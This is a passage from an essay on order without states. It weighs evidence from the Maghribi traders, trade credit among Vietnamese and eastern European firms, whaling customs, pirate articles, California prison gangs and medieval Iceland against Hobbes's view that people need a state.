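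Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), reply that none of these examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that a web of trusted associates helped with informal enforcement.

Some of the quarrel is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie inferred from the word "court" in a translation that Abūn faced his accusers in a court of law. Greif answers that the original word is *majlis*, which could be any hall where people gathered. Greif's reading seems stronger here. It is less clear why Khallūf was generous over the pepper. Greif thinks he was protecting his name among the traders, Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to an unhappy partnership, and either or both could be true.

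Yaḥyā's case involves both kinds of enforcement. The merchant in Fustat had already appealed to a Jewish court several times without result, and now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā wrote that he would accept the court's ruling and only wanted to clear his name. The court apparently could not make him pay, but both men still wanted its support.

According to Greif, all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct, all in Jewish rather than Muslim courts. In a main collection of 745 documents, he counts 29 court records, of which at most six concern trade disputes. Elsewhere he counts only 26 court records among the full 818 documents, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in a smaller collection, though both counts are small. Greif had already objected in his first rebuttal,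 *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), that many of the critics' examples had nothing to do with trade.

Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Geniza, a storeroom for Hebrew writing, would miss cases in Muslim courts, which used Arabic script. Greif replies that many Arabic documents ended up there anyway, and that traders who filled their letters with gossip would surely have mentioned suing an agent. His reply is persuasive but not conclusive, because he accepts that there might also be few lawsuits if the courts were effective.

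The weakness of the Jewish courts is a better reason to believe in Greif's informal penalties than the small number of lawsuits. The courts struggled to reach people who moved away, could not check an agent's report, and awarded neither damages nor interest. An agent in Sicily tempted to cheat a merchant in Egypt would have had little to fear from them. Around 1075, for example, Yahūda ben Mūsā formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj, who then avoided sending any accounts or money. Yahūda took no legal action for about ten years, until he heard that Abraham was in Fustat.

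The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In 2008, according to quotations in Greif's online summary of the dispute, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, the critics called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts. By 2012 they thought the evidence too poor for "sensible conclusions" about how much the legal system mattered. Greif chose the quotations and is hardly neutral, but he too accepts that the traders used courts. He thinks courts made reputation more effective by making misconduct public.

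Five episodes are enough to show that news of cheating travelled between ports and hurt people, but not how many agents stayed honest because of it, or whether the whole group reliably shunned cheats rather than just the victim's friends. Four lawsuits show only that some traders tried the courts. On this evidence, reputation probably did more than judges to keep distant agents honest, which makes the Maghribis a much better example of private enforcement than the merchants at Champagne.

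The Maghribi traders still lived under states. Muslim rulers gave the Jewish courts authority, and the traders depended on those rulers to keep the ports open and reasonably safe. The rulers could also be dangerous. One trader sent a brother and a son to Fustat with goods to sell, and the brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran off and left a large debt. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him and seized the goods. They also caught the son and another relative, who both died after torture.

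### A possible order and an actual one

The 1990 model would still be sound if every judge at Champagne had worked for the count. It shows that even selfish strangers can keep promises that nobody enforces, as long as checking a partner's record is easy and the temptation to cheat is not too great. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, doubts whether the law merchant existed as a legal code, but values the model for showing that traders need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, not the partner's whole history.

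However, the model is not evidence that any real market met these conditions. Economists relied on the fairs to show that, but the fairs had the count's wardens. Guha sets out to explain how private judges at Champagne could have survived for centuries without becoming corrupt. If there were no private judges there, the improved model explains something that did not happen. It might still describe some other market, but we would need evidence that such a market existed.

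Edwards and Ogilvie accuse Greif of a similar mistake with the Maghribis. If a threat of exclusion works perfectly, nobody cheats or is excluded, so a theorist could treat a complete lack of evidence as proof that the threat works. Greif rejects the charge and has repeatedly warned that a model that could produce a behaviour may not explain it. He answers with the five episodes, which are at least the right kind of evidence because they record traders reacting to other people's quarrels.

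The model also leaves out violence. People in it can cheat a partner and refuse to pay damages, but they can't rob a rival on the road or threaten the judge. Merchants travelling to the Champagne fairs did face violence. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed a party of moneychangers on their way to the fair at Provins. He had no trading reputation to lose, so a record of unpaid judgments would not have helped the victims. The count of Champagne wrote to the regent of France demanding compensation for them. The next year, after another nobleman seized merchants' goods, the count offered to help the regent march against the culprit with an army.

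## Small firms in Vietnam and eastern Europe

Small factories in Vietnam and eastern Europe in the 1990s made it possible to compare how firms traded with more or less help from courts. This is close to the test nobody can run on Champagne, which is whether the merchants would still have paid without the count's courts. Governments in Vietnam and eastern Europe let private business return after decades of central planning, but they were slower to build courts that could serve it. Factory owners everywhere had to decide whether to hand over goods to customers who promised to pay later, but some could expect much more help from a judge than others if a customer broke that promise.

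### Who could rely on a court

For *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (1999), McMillan and Woodruff surveyed 259 non-state manufacturers, in Hanoi in 1995–6 and in Ho Chi Minh City in 1997. The median firm had 32 employees, and most firms were less than four years old. For *Courts and Relational Contracts* (2002), Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff adapted the survey for 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine.

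The economists asked managers whether they could use the courts to enforce a contract with a customer or supplier. They measured trust by trade credit, the share of a bill that the customer pays after delivery. A seller who gives credit risks losing both the goods and the money. The table takes the answers on courts from *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order* (McMillan and Woodruff 2000) and the figures on credit and disputes from the two surveys. The credit figures leave out state-owned customers.

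| Country | Managers who thought courts could enforce contracts | Average share of bill paid after delivery | Firms with a dispute that used a court in the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 9% | 38% | not given |
| Ukraine | 55% | 38% | 67% |
| Russia | 56% | 11% | 54% |
| Slovakia | 68% | 70% | 33% |
| Poland | 73% | 84% | 48% |
| Romania | 87% | 49% | 30% |

Ukrainian managers had little confidence in their courts, yet two-thirds of those with a dispute had used them. Romanian managers had the most confidence in their courts and used them least. Johnson and colleagues therefore relied mainly on managers' beliefs about the courts, because firms may rarely need to go to court when everyone expects the courts to work.

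Vietnamese firms gave as much trade credit as Ukrainian firms and over three times as much as Russian ones. If trade credit depended on courts, they would have given by far the least. The comparison is rough because credit also depends on inflation, banks and the customs of each industry. Romanian banks, for example, charged about 55 per cent interest a year, which made even a short wait for payment costly.

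### Trading without courts in Vietnam

Vietnamese managers had a low opinion of the courts. One said they "normally just create more problems". Only 2 per cent would have taken a dispute over the quality of goods to a court or the local authorities. Trade associations gave little help either. Nearly half the firms belonged to one, but only 13 per cent of all firms said theirs provided information about who could be trusted, and only 6 per cent said it helped with contracts or disputes.

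Managers investigated customers before selling to them. They talked to a customer's neighbours and other suppliers, and in 46 per cent of the relationships they visited the customer's shop or factory before the first sale. They started with small deals and increased the credit as they learned more. When a manufacturer had to invest in something that only one buyer wanted, it could protect itself by asking for part of the payment in advance.

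When a customer failed to pay, managers often preferred to work out new terms rather than end the relationship. One manager, owed 60 million dong (about $5,500) by a wholesaler, considered hiring a private agency to collect the debt but feared upsetting other customers. Another thought people preferred a supplier who "will not kill them when they have difficulties". In the repeated game, Chris never deals with Pat again after being cheated. A real supplier may not know whether a customer is dishonest or has just had a bad month, and loses business in either case by cutting the customer off.

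McMillan and Woodruff compared 224 relationships with customers to see which ones involved more credit. These were the main differences, after allowing for the firm's industry and city:

- If the seller's most important competitor was within a kilometre, the customer paid about 13 percentage points less of the bill on credit. A customer who can easily buy elsewhere has less to lose by defaulting.
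- After two years of dealing together, the customer paid about 14 points more on credit than at the start.
- If the seller first heard of the customer through other manufacturers or a business association, the figure was 10 to 20 points higher.
- If the seller talked to the customer's other suppliers at least once a month, it was about 19 points higher.

Business contacts could have helped sellers identify good customers or punish bad ones. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that information from others should matter less once a seller knows the customer, whereas the threat of a bad reputation should last. The effect of contacts did last, so they concluded that networks helped to punish defaulters. That is plausible, but it does not fit easily with managers' reluctance to punish anybody. Perhaps customers feared damage to their reputations even though suppliers seldom caused it.

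Sellers gave no more credit to customers they had found through relatives than to other customers, and managers who spoke Chinese gave no more credit than other managers. In the 1960s, ethnic Chinese merchants in South Vietnam reportedly refused to deal with anyone who had broken their word. The manufacturers of the 1990s managed without such a close community, or anything like the religious ties that Richman thinks the diamond trade needs.

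But the survey covers mostly successes. McMillan and Woodruff found their firms through the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, whose members were probably doing better than average. They studied only relationships that were still going, so firms already ruined by unpaid bills were left out. In 47 per cent of the relationships, the customer got no credit. The goods were fairly simple, and in three-quarters of cases the manufacturer sold the same product to other customers. The survey shows that a good deal of ordinary trade can survive without courts, but it doesn't show how much more trade there would have been with them.

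### What trust in the courts changed

In the European survey, managers who trusted the courts let customers pay, on average, about 5 percentage points more of the bill on credit. Personal ties had a larger effect. Customers whom the seller had found through friends, family or business contacts paid about 15 points more on credit, and the share on credit rose by about 12 points once the two sides had dealt with each other for more than two months.

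Courts mattered most early in a trading relationship. In relationships no more than two months old, trust in the courts was associated with 17 points more credit. In relationships older than a year, the difference was 4.5 points, small enough to be chance. The repeated game suggests a reason. Suppose a supplier is worth 10 a month to a customer. An established customer who gives each month nine-tenths the weight of the one before would lose future trade worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90 by defaulting. A new customer who may not be back, and gives each month half the weight of the one before, would lose 10. If the bill is 30, the established customer pays even without a court, but the new one pays only if a court adds an expected penalty of at least 20.

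Courts also seemed to matter more when the two sides could easily do without each other. Trust in the courts was associated with about 10 points more credit when each side could find a replacement within a week, but with almost no more when both would have needed longer.

Johnson and colleagues also asked managers what they would do if a firm they had never bought from offered to supply an input for 10 per cent less. Half said they would switch, about a third would buy from both suppliers, and 16 per cent would refuse. Among managers who trusted the courts, 14 per cent would refuse, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not. The gap was still 7 points after the economists allowed for differences between the firms, their suppliers and what they were buying.

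The gap was wider for custom-made inputs, which are hard to replace if a new supplier lets the buyer down. Among managers buying these inputs, 21 per cent of those who trusted the courts would have refused the offer, compared with 33 per cent of those who did not. For standard goods the figures were 13 and 16 per cent. After the same adjustments, the gap for custom-made inputs grew to 21 percentage points. That estimate comes from only 264 relationships, so the unadjusted difference of 12 points is probably more reliable.

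This fits Richman's complaint that private enforcement keeps newcomers out. Firms that already know each other can trade without a judge, so someone who studies only them will find little evidence that courts are needed. Exclusion hurts the new firm that offers a better price and the buyer who keeps paying too much.

### Beliefs about courts and changes to courts

These estimates come mostly from comparing managers in the same country and industry, who lived under the same laws. They therefore show what correlated with *believing* in the courts, and a trusting person might trust both judges and customers. Johnson and colleagues checked whether the believers were simply more reliable people. If they were, their own suppliers should have given them more credit, but the suppliers did not. This check is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because a manager can be trusting without being especially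 trustworthy.

The results are also weaker country by country. Trust in the courts went with more credit in every country, but the link was strong enough to rule out chance with much confidence only in Slovakia. The same was true of willingness to try a new supplier, and in Poland that link was close to zero. Slovakia was the only country where the survey covered several cities. Business courts were run locally, so Slovak managers in different cities may have faced courts that actually differed in quality, which would make the result there more believable than the rest.

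Studying changes in the courts themselves gives better evidence than asking managers what they think of judges. The economist Matthieu Chemin studied one such change in India in *Does Court Speed Shape Economic Activity?* (2012). A 2002 reform of civil procedure was meant to speed up lawsuits, and it changed more in some states than in others because some had already adopted parts of it. Chemin found that the reform led to fewer broken contracts, more investment and easier access to finance, which supports the view that courts add something to informal trade.

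But courts can also damage an informal arrangement, as the repeated game suggested. Rachel Kranton and Anand Swamy use historical records and a formal model to describe a likely case in *The Hazards of Piecemeal Reform* (1999). When the British introduced civil courts in the Bombay Deccan, in western India, more lenders competed for farmers' business. A lender who expected to keep a farmer as a client had a reason to help after a bad harvest, but that reason weakened once the farmer could easily borrow from someone else the next year. Farmers probably got cheaper loans in good years and less help in bad ones. Vietnamese suppliers who were lenient with struggling customers might also have become less so if better courts had made customers easier to replace.

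### Porat's reply

McMillan and Woodruff concluded that social networks and gossip substitute for courts, whereas business networks and trade associations work with them. An association might, for instance, sue a cheat to discourage others, even when the lawsuit costs more than it recovers. The legal scholar Ariel Porat replied in *Enforcing Contracts in Dysfunctional Legal Systems* (2000) that public and private order are too closely connected to sort countries into those with one and those with the other. Porat argued that even the best courts cost money, take time and make mistakes, so people everywhere supplement them, and that bad courts are usually bad only at certain things.

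Porat argues that the form of private order depends on why the courts fail. If judges know too little about business but officials still enforce judgments, traders can appoint expert arbitrators and leave enforcement to the state. If those officials are corrupt too, arbitration is not enough and traders have to rely on shunning. Courts may also work well for most industries and badly for one, such as diamonds, where a public trial exposes things that dealers want to keep private.

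Porat also suggests that courts should subtract whatever the cheat has already lost through private penalties from the damages they award, which would give both sides better incentives. This could encourage cheating where neither penalty is enough to deter it alone. The trader in the earlier game stood to gain 60 by cheating, and to lose 40 in future business plus an even chance of paying 50 in court. If the court subtracted the 40, the trader would face an even chance of paying only 10. The total expected loss would fall from 65 to 45, which is less than the gain from cheating.

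The European results fit Porat's main argument. Firms relied on courts when dealing with strangers and otherwise on relationships. Among Russian firms that reported a dispute, 54 per cent had used a court in the latest one, and 48 per cent said they had used a private agency that specialised in such cases. Mexican shoe manufacturers, whom McMillan and Woodruff also discuss, combined the two more deliberately. Their trade associations circulated lists of retailers who didn't pay and sent lawyers round the country to sue if necessary, although one association said a phone call was usually enough. Courts alone were of limited use. One manufacturer won a retailer's car in a lawsuit, but the retailer sold it before it could be collected.

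Porat's explanation of why private order takes different forms is harder to test, because managers were asked whether courts could enforce contracts, not what was wrong with the courts. Arbitration was rare in Vietnam, as Porat would expect where people have no faith in enforcement. Yet over 57 per cent of firms in both Russia and Ukraine belonged to associations that offered arbitration or information about trading partners, compared with 18 per cent in Poland, where more managers trusted the courts. Johnson and colleagues counted the two services together, so these associations may have been sharing information about cheats, which doesn't require courts, rather than arbitrating.

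Vietnam is the strongest counterexample to the claim that informal trade always depends on courts. About nine in ten managers thought the courts could not enforce a contract, yet sellers gave some credit in most of the relationships studied. Fear of a lawsuit can hardly explain why so many customers paid. Vietnam is better evidence than the diamond dealers in New York, where courts were always available.

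But Vietnam lacked only one of the five kinds of state support. It had police and a powerful one-party government, its constitution had protected private property since 1992, and state-owned enterprises made up 40 per cent of the customers that managers described. The survey doesn't show whether a manufacturer would still have delivered on credit if armed men could have taken the truck. Russian shopkeepers had more reason to worry about such theft. In a survey by Zhuravskaya and Frye that Johnson and colleagues cite, a third said private protection organisations enforced agreements, but far more said these organisations protected them from other criminals.

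## Whalers, pirates and prison gangs

Vietnam's factory owners rarely relied on judges, but they could still call the police. Whalers in the Pacific were months away from the nearest police officer. Pirates and imprisoned drug dealers were closer to courts, but those courts were more likely to punish them than to enforce their bargains. All three groups still had rules about who owned what and when members could fight.

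### Who owned a struck whale

In the nineteenth century a single whale could be worth $3,000, about four times what an average American family earned in a year. Crews often had reason to argue over one, because a whale could break free from the ship that had harpooned it and die at the hands of another. Ellickson's article on whaling describes three main rules for deciding who owned it:

- Fast-fish, loose-fish. Off Greenland, British whalers held that a whale belonged to a boat for as long as a line joined the two. If the whale broke free, anyone could take it. Crews there hunted right whales, which are slow and mild, so the line usually held.
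- Iron holds the whale. Many American crews hunted sperm whales, which fight harder and dive deeper, so lines often broke. The first crew to fix a harpoon in the whale owned it even without a line, as long as they kept up the chase and claimed it before another crew began stripping the blubber.
- Equal shares. Sperm whales swam in large schools around the Galápagos. A crew could harpoon a whale with a wooden float attached, which tired it out, and then split it evenly with whoever finally killed it. The first ship could therefore tag as many whales as possible and leave the killing to later arrivals.

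Each rule rewarded the crew that did the hardest part of the hunt, but also let others take whales that the first crew had lost. Whalers never adopted the simpler rule that whoever held the carcass owned it. That rule would have encouraged crews to hang back while others took the risks.

Captains had good reason to respect these rules because they kept meeting each other. In 1857 half of all American whaling ships sailed from New Bedford, Massachusetts. Ships that met at sea often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the captains swapped letters and news. News that a captain had stolen a whale off Japan could therefore reach home before he returned.

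Ellickson thinks whalers chose each rule to suit the whales they hunted, but warns that explanations after the fact can be too neat. The historian Robert Deal argues in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* that Americans had already used the iron rule for bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic, so they can't have invented it for sperm whales. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012) tested Ellickson's idea in a laboratory and found that two kinds of prey were not enough to produce two different rules. These are problems for Ellickson's theory that norms make a group richer. They matter less to the case against Hobbes, since whalers could have settled their disputes without a state even if they chose their rules badly.

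### Whaling custom in court

Some disputes did reach a judge. In *Swift v. Gifford* (1872), the crew of the *Rainbow*, a New Bedford ship, harpooned a whale in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and lost it. The crew of the *Hercules*, also from New Bedford, killed the whale, but the *Rainbow*'s captain found his harpoon in the carcass and took the whale. The owners of the *Hercules* sued in the federal district court for Massachusetts. The two sides agreed in writing that experienced whalers would testify to the iron rule. The judge accepted the rule as a reasonable custom and let the *Rainbow*'s owners keep the whale.

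*Ghen v. Rich* (1881) concerned a finback whale, a species so fast that crews killed it from a distance with an exploding lance. The carcass sank and washed up days later on Cape Cod, where a stranger found and sold it. By local custom, a beached finback belonged to whoever had killed it, and the finder got a small reward. The judge upheld the custom, reasoning that nobody would hunt finbacks if any passer-by could keep them. Ellickson credits the Cape's small communities with making beachcombers respect the whalers' rule, though they evidently failed to do so in this case, since the whaler had to go to court.

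In *The Law of the Whale Hunt* (2016), Deal argues that judges "largely invented" the settled customs they were looking for. Whaling ships sailed under rival flags, so a court could avoid favouring any nation's law by relying on a custom that all whalers shared. In *Swift*, the judge did not have to test whether the custom was real because of the written agreement. Even Ellickson doubts that New Englanders followed it as uniformly as the two sides said.

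According to Deal's dissertation, *Laws of Honour* (2010), whaling captains knew a few maxims, often understood them poorly, and largely ignored what judges said about them. They settled arguments instead by using peer pressure and physical intimidation, asking nearby captains to arbitrate, and appealing to a shared sense of fairness.

If Deal is right, the whalers kept the peace with even less law than Ellickson thought. Their success would also be harder to copy, because strangers can learn a written rule about harpoons more easily than they can learn to compromise like people who grew up in the same few ports. Deal and Ellickson agree that the whalers' close ties were essential.

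### Ships that came home

Whaling ships spent three years or more at sea, but they came home. A captain who took another crew's whale in the Pacific might later meet the whale's owners on the wharf in New Bedford, and a $3,000 whale was worth a lawsuit. The threat of being sued could in principle have influenced how whalers behaved even on the other side of the world.

The state can't have supplied the whalers' rules. According to Ellickson, American whalers managed for more than a century without any reported American decision on who owned a whale at sea. Over the same period, every British decision supported some rule other than the one Americans were increasingly using. A captain might still have feared that a judge would make him pay for outright theft, but he could not have found the iron rule in a law report.

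All five reported cases about whales taken at sea, four from American courts and one from Hawaii, arose in the Sea of Okhotsk after 1850. Ellickson suggests that the industry was in decline by then, so captains had less future business to lose by cheating. Repeated-game theory predicts such cheating, but the timing of the cases fits poorly. Angela Fernandez notes in her Jotwell review of Deal's book that most bad seasons produced no lawsuits. One of the five disputes, *Taber v. Jenny*, arose in 1852, which may have been the fishery's best season.

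The whalers are therefore good evidence that people can define property without a state, but weaker evidence that they can keep the peace without one, because their home states still had courts. A captain who opened fire on a rival crew would have had to explain himself to a court at home, with his own sailors as witnesses.

Their order also did not protect the whales from overhunting. Until about 1850, according to Deal, whalers generally believed that they could not wipe out a species. By the time they knew better, coal oil and petroleum were replacing whale oil, and they saw no point in saving the animals. Ellickson adds that New Englanders may have gained from a quick slaughter, which left fewer whales for foreign competitors. A group can settle disputes over individual whales very well and still do lasting damage, mostly to other people.

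### Pirates and their articles

Pirates could not enforce their contracts in court, and a court that learned of such a contract might hang them. Peter Leeson's *An-arrgh-chy* (2007) describes how early eighteenth-century pirates nevertheless governed crews that averaged about 80 men.

Many pirates had worked on merchant ships, whose owners stayed on land and gave the captain almost total power so that he would protect their property. Captains could use that power to beat sailors, cut their food or dock their wages. Pirates had stolen their ship and had no absent owner to satisfy, so they elected their own captain and could vote him out. He had absolute command only in a chase or a battle. At other times an elected quartermaster handed out food and plunder, settled quarrels and punished offenders, which made it harder for the captain to cheat the crew.

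Pirate crews wrote their rules in articles, which members signed and swore to obey. On Bartholomew Roberts's ship, the captain and the quartermaster each took two shares of the plunder, a few officers took slightly more than one, and everyone else took one. A man who lost a limb received 800 Spanish dollars. Members had to settle quarrels on shore with sword and pistol, and anyone who deserted in battle faced death or marooning.

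These articles come from *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), a colourful book whose author is still uncertain. According to the book, Roberts's men threw the original overboard before they were captured. But former captives also described the elections and the quartermaster's powers, so the general account is probably accurate.

In a later book, Leeson uses pirates to attack Hobbes's view that people always need a government. Pirates do show that people can write and keep a constitution without help from a state, but they may still have had a sovereign. Hobbes allowed the sovereign to be an assembly instead of a king. A pirate crew voted on its affairs and could maroon or kill anyone who disobeyed, so it looks a lot like a small state ruled by an assembly.

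### Did danger hold the crews together?

Perhaps pirates cooperated because they all faced hanging. Signing the articles increased that risk, since prosecutors could treat a signature as proof that a sailor had joined willingly. After that, he could not easily go home. In 1717 George I offered to pardon pirates who surrendered, and hundreds accepted. Some later returned to piracy, but the response suggests that many had stayed partly because they had nowhere safe to go.

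However, danger can't explain the rules. Navy sailors also faced death together, but they served under captains they had not chosen. Danger also didn't stop pirates from disagreeing. In 1718 Charles Vane refused to attack a French warship. The next day his crew voted to replace him and sent him off in a small sloop with the men who had taken his side. They settled the dispute without bloodshed, even though all of them were armed.

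The evidence from pirates covers only a short time. Most crews lasted no more than a few years, and British authorities hanged several hundred pirates between 1716 and 1726. Nobody knows whether the pirates' articles would have kept order for a generation, or among pirates who had grown rich enough to retire.

Pirates were much less restrained with everyone else. They tortured captives to find hidden valuables. In January 1722 Roberts's crew demanded a ransom in gold from each ship at Whydah, in West Africa. The captain of the *Porcupine* refused to pay, so the pirates burned the ship with about eighty enslaved people chained on board. Leeson argues that a reputation for cruelty towards those who resisted persuaded other crews to surrender without a fight. The pirates' order thus made them better at robbing people, and they lived off trade that states had made safe enough to be worth robbing.

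### From the convict code to the gangs

For more than a hundred years, California's prisons had no powerful gangs. Inmates followed the "convict code", an unwritten set of rules against lying, stealing, complaining and informing. Nobody was in charge of enforcing it. Inmates who followed the code could expect others to back them up, while those who repeatedly broke it had few friends and were easy victims.

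David Skarbek (2024) explains in *The political economy of criminal governance* that this worked while prisoners were few and had similar backgrounds. From the late 1950s the prison population grew quickly and became more diverse, with more people serving their first sentence. Inmates could no longer keep track of everyone's reputation. Violence and riots spread in the 1960s, and some inmates formed gangs to protect themselves. The gangs soon moved into drugs and extortion.

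Nearly every inmate now has to join a racial group, and a gang controls each group and answers for its members. If a white inmate doesn't pay a Black dealer for drugs, the white gang has to pay the debt or punish the inmate. The dealer only needs to know which group a customer belongs to, not his history. Greif thinks a merchant's home town answered for his debts in much the same way at the Champagne fairs.

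Gangs even complain when their rivals are slow to take in new arrivals, though every recruit makes a rival stronger. This makes sense if each gang wants somebody to hold responsible when a newcomer causes trouble, and it suggests that gangs aren't simply preparing to fight each other.

Comparisons with other prisons support Skarbek's explanation. In Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek says South Carolina's much smaller prison system has no dominant gangs like California's and still runs on something like the convict code. Inmates there can't leave either, so confinement alone doesn't produce gang rule. Skarbek's *The Puzzle of Global Prison Order* adds that inmates in well-run Scandinavian prisons make little effort to govern themselves. But these systems also differ in staffing, sentences and the crime outside their walls, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

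### Taxing the streets from a cell

The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang with about 300 full members, taxes Hispanic drug dealers across much of Southern California. Los Angeles alone has an estimated 21,000 Hispanic street gang members, roughly 70 for each member of the Mexican Mafia, and many of them have guns. The dealers pay because they expect to go to jail, where they will arrive unarmed and with few allies, and the gang's supporters will be waiting. If a dealer stays free, the gang can still hurt a friend or brother in jail.

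Suppose the gang demands a tax *t*, and the dealer thinks he will go to jail with probability *p*. Let *h* be the harm he would suffer there for not paying, measured as the amount he would pay to avoid it. He should pay the tax if *ph* is greater than *t*. If the tax is $5,000 and the harm is $20,000, he should pay whenever the chance of jail is above one in four. In Los Angeles in 2004, nearly half of people released on parole were back in prison within three years, so the threat is easy to believe.

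Who pays the gang is good evidence that its power comes from the jails. The gang doesn't tax Black or white dealers, whose own gangs protect them inside. It can't tax Hispanic dealers in Santa Clara County, where a rival gang, Nuestra Familia, controls the jails and collects the taxes. When the Maravilla gangs of East Los Angeles refused to pay between 1993 and 2006, their members suffered constant beatings and stabbings in jail.

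The Mexican Mafia usually demands 25 to 30 per cent of a dealer's revenue. In return, it punishes people who rob paying dealers and settles disputes over territory. Skarbek applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit", a robber who stays in one place and so does better by taking a regular share and keeping his victims productive than by taking everything at once.

In the 1990s the prison gang also banned drive-by shootings, which endangered bystanders and drew police attention to every gang in the area. No single street gang had enough reason to stop on its own, but the prison gang could enforce the ban by having street gang members stabbed. Maine's lobster fishers had the same problem with the number of traps, and they went to the legislature for a limit.

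### When punishment strengthens a gang

Californian officials spent decades trying to suppress the Mexican Mafia, but the state unintentionally supported it. The state built the prison walls, paid the guards, decided who would live together and stopped anyone from leaving. It also banned the drug trade, so dealers could not take a thief to the police or a debtor to court. Diamond dealers punish a cheat by shutting him out, but violence is a much more reliable threat in prison because the cheat can't get away.

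*Counterproductive punishment* (Lessing, 2017) uses a formal model to show that a higher chance of imprisonment and harsher sentences can give prison gangs more power over criminals on the street. In the tax example, *p* rises when the police arrest more dealers, so the gang can demand more. Lessing also finds that incarceration rose sharply in several places in the Americas before prison gangs extended their power. This order of events fits the model, but a crime wave could have caused both the arrests and the growth of the gangs.

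States have fostered criminal order in other ways. Skarbek cites Gemma Dipoppa's research on northern Italy, where mafias found a market for illegal workers because the government enforced labour laws well enough to make legal workers expensive. In Mexico, drug traffickers had stable arrangements with officials while one party dominated politics. Those arrangements broke down as the country became more democratic and less corrupt, and murders rose to record levels.

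The Mexican Mafia complicates the state-background objection. It would lose its hold over the dealers if California emptied its jails, so its order clearly depends on the state. But the state neither wrote nor enforced the gang's rules. A critic who shows that an informal order would collapse without a state still has to show whether the state was helping it, fighting it or merely locking up its members.

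### Small sovereigns

The Mexican Mafia is close to a sovereign for the dealers it taxes. It collects revenue, forbids some kinds of violence and can hurt almost anyone who disobeys. Hobbes's theory allows for such a ruler. In *Leviathan*, a commonwealth can begin by conquest, when people submit to someone stronger out of fear, and the conqueror has the same rights as a ruler people have chosen. California's inmates did without rulers while they were few enough to know each other. Once there were too many for that, several gangs came to rule them, and no gang ruled the others. The prison case supports Hobbes more than the whalers do, although prisoners have unusually few alternatives.

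Inmates who submit to a gang face the same problem pirates had with captains, which is that a leader with enough power to protect them can also rob them. Nuestra Familia's founders wrote a constitution to deal with this. It gives the general "supreme power", but his captains can remove him if all of them sign a statement. If he dismisses a captain in peacetime, the members under that captain elect the replacement. Members can't protect themselves by quitting, because the penalty for leaving is death.

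Other inmates have much less protection. Gang leaders inspect the papers of new arrivals and have sex offenders beaten until they ask to move. An inmate may not learn that a gang has tried and convicted him until the attack begins, and he cannot appeal even a death sentence. Skarbek doesn't claim that the gangs made California's prisons less violent. The gangs grew along with the prison population, and nobody can observe the same crowded prisons without them.

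## Medieval Iceland and Somalia after 1991

Pirates and prison gangs had states as enemies, but medieval Iceland had no state, and neither did most of Somalia for years after 1991. Hobbes's critics cite these two societies more than any others. They are harder tests of order without a state than a diamond bourse or a whaling fleet, because a whole society includes thieves, paupers and friendless people whom such groups would not admit.

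### Law without police

Norse settlers began arriving in Iceland around 870. In 930 they founded a national assembly, the Althing, which met outdoors every summer. Its council of chieftains made the law, and its courts heard cases from all over the island. Iceland had no king, army or police. The only public official was the lawspeaker, who recited the law from memory and, as Gogłoza (2018) notes in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, had no executive powers.

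A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. It carried a vote in the council and the right to appoint judges, but it was worth little without followers. Each farmer with full rights had to follow a chieftain, but could switch to another by declaring it before witnesses at a set time of year. After about 965, the new chieftain normally had to come from the farmer's own quarter of the island. A chieftain who gave poor help in disputes could therefore lose followers to a rival.

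In medieval Iceland, if someone killed a farmer's brother, the farmer himself had to prosecute the killer. A court could award compensation or declare the killer an outlaw, whom anyone could then kill without penalty. No official enforced the judgment, so the farmer had to do it with relatives, his chieftain or men he hired. Most people settled their quarrels through mediation or arbitration before enforcement became necessary. William Ian Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* describes how, even in feuds, each side kept count of injuries and neighbours pressed both to settle.

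### Selling a claim to someone stronger

In medieval Iceland, a victim too weak to enforce a judgment could transfer the claim to somebody stronger, who would pursue the case and keep the proceeds. David Friedman discussed this arrangement in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), the article that made Iceland a favourite example of private ordering.

Suppose a court awards a poor farmer 100 ounces of silver, but he has only a one-in-ten chance of making the offender pay. The claim is worth 10 ounces to him. A chieftain has an eight-in-ten chance but would spend 30 ounces on collecting, so the claim is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to him. Both gain from a sale at any price between 10 and 50, and the offender now expects to lose 80 instead of 10. Letting victims sell their claims therefore discourages people from harming the poor, even if the poor get a bad price.

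The price depends on competition among the chieftains. If several want the claim, the farmer may get nearly 50, but if only one lives close enough to help, he may get little more than 10. He may not be able to sell it at all if the offender is the most powerful chieftain in the district.

*Eyrbyggja saga* shows how the weak could get help through this trade but might lose their land. Ulfar, a freed slave, transfers his property to the chieftain Arnkel in return for protection from a violent neighbour, Thorolf. Arnkel hangs some of Thorolf's slaves for trying to burn down Ulfar's house. Thorolf then gives a valuable wood to a rival chieftain, Snorri, who takes up the case and wins compensation for the slaves. Ulfar is murdered anyway, and Arnkel takes over the farm. The historian Jesse Byock uses episodes like this to explain how chieftains grew rich by acting as advocates.

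### Who could choose a chieftain

Friedman's article became popular with anarcho-capitalists, who want private firms to take over law and policing. They treat chieftains as businesses competing for customers. Gogłoza objects that most Icelanders were not customers. At the start of the twelfth century, about 4,560 of some 60,000 people were farmers with full rights. Farmhands and servants counted as followers of whichever chieftain their master had chosen. Adults without a farm had to join somebody's household, and had four days each May to make or renew the arrangement. An able-bodied person who belonged to no household could become an outlaw, and anyone could castrate or kill such a person without penalty.

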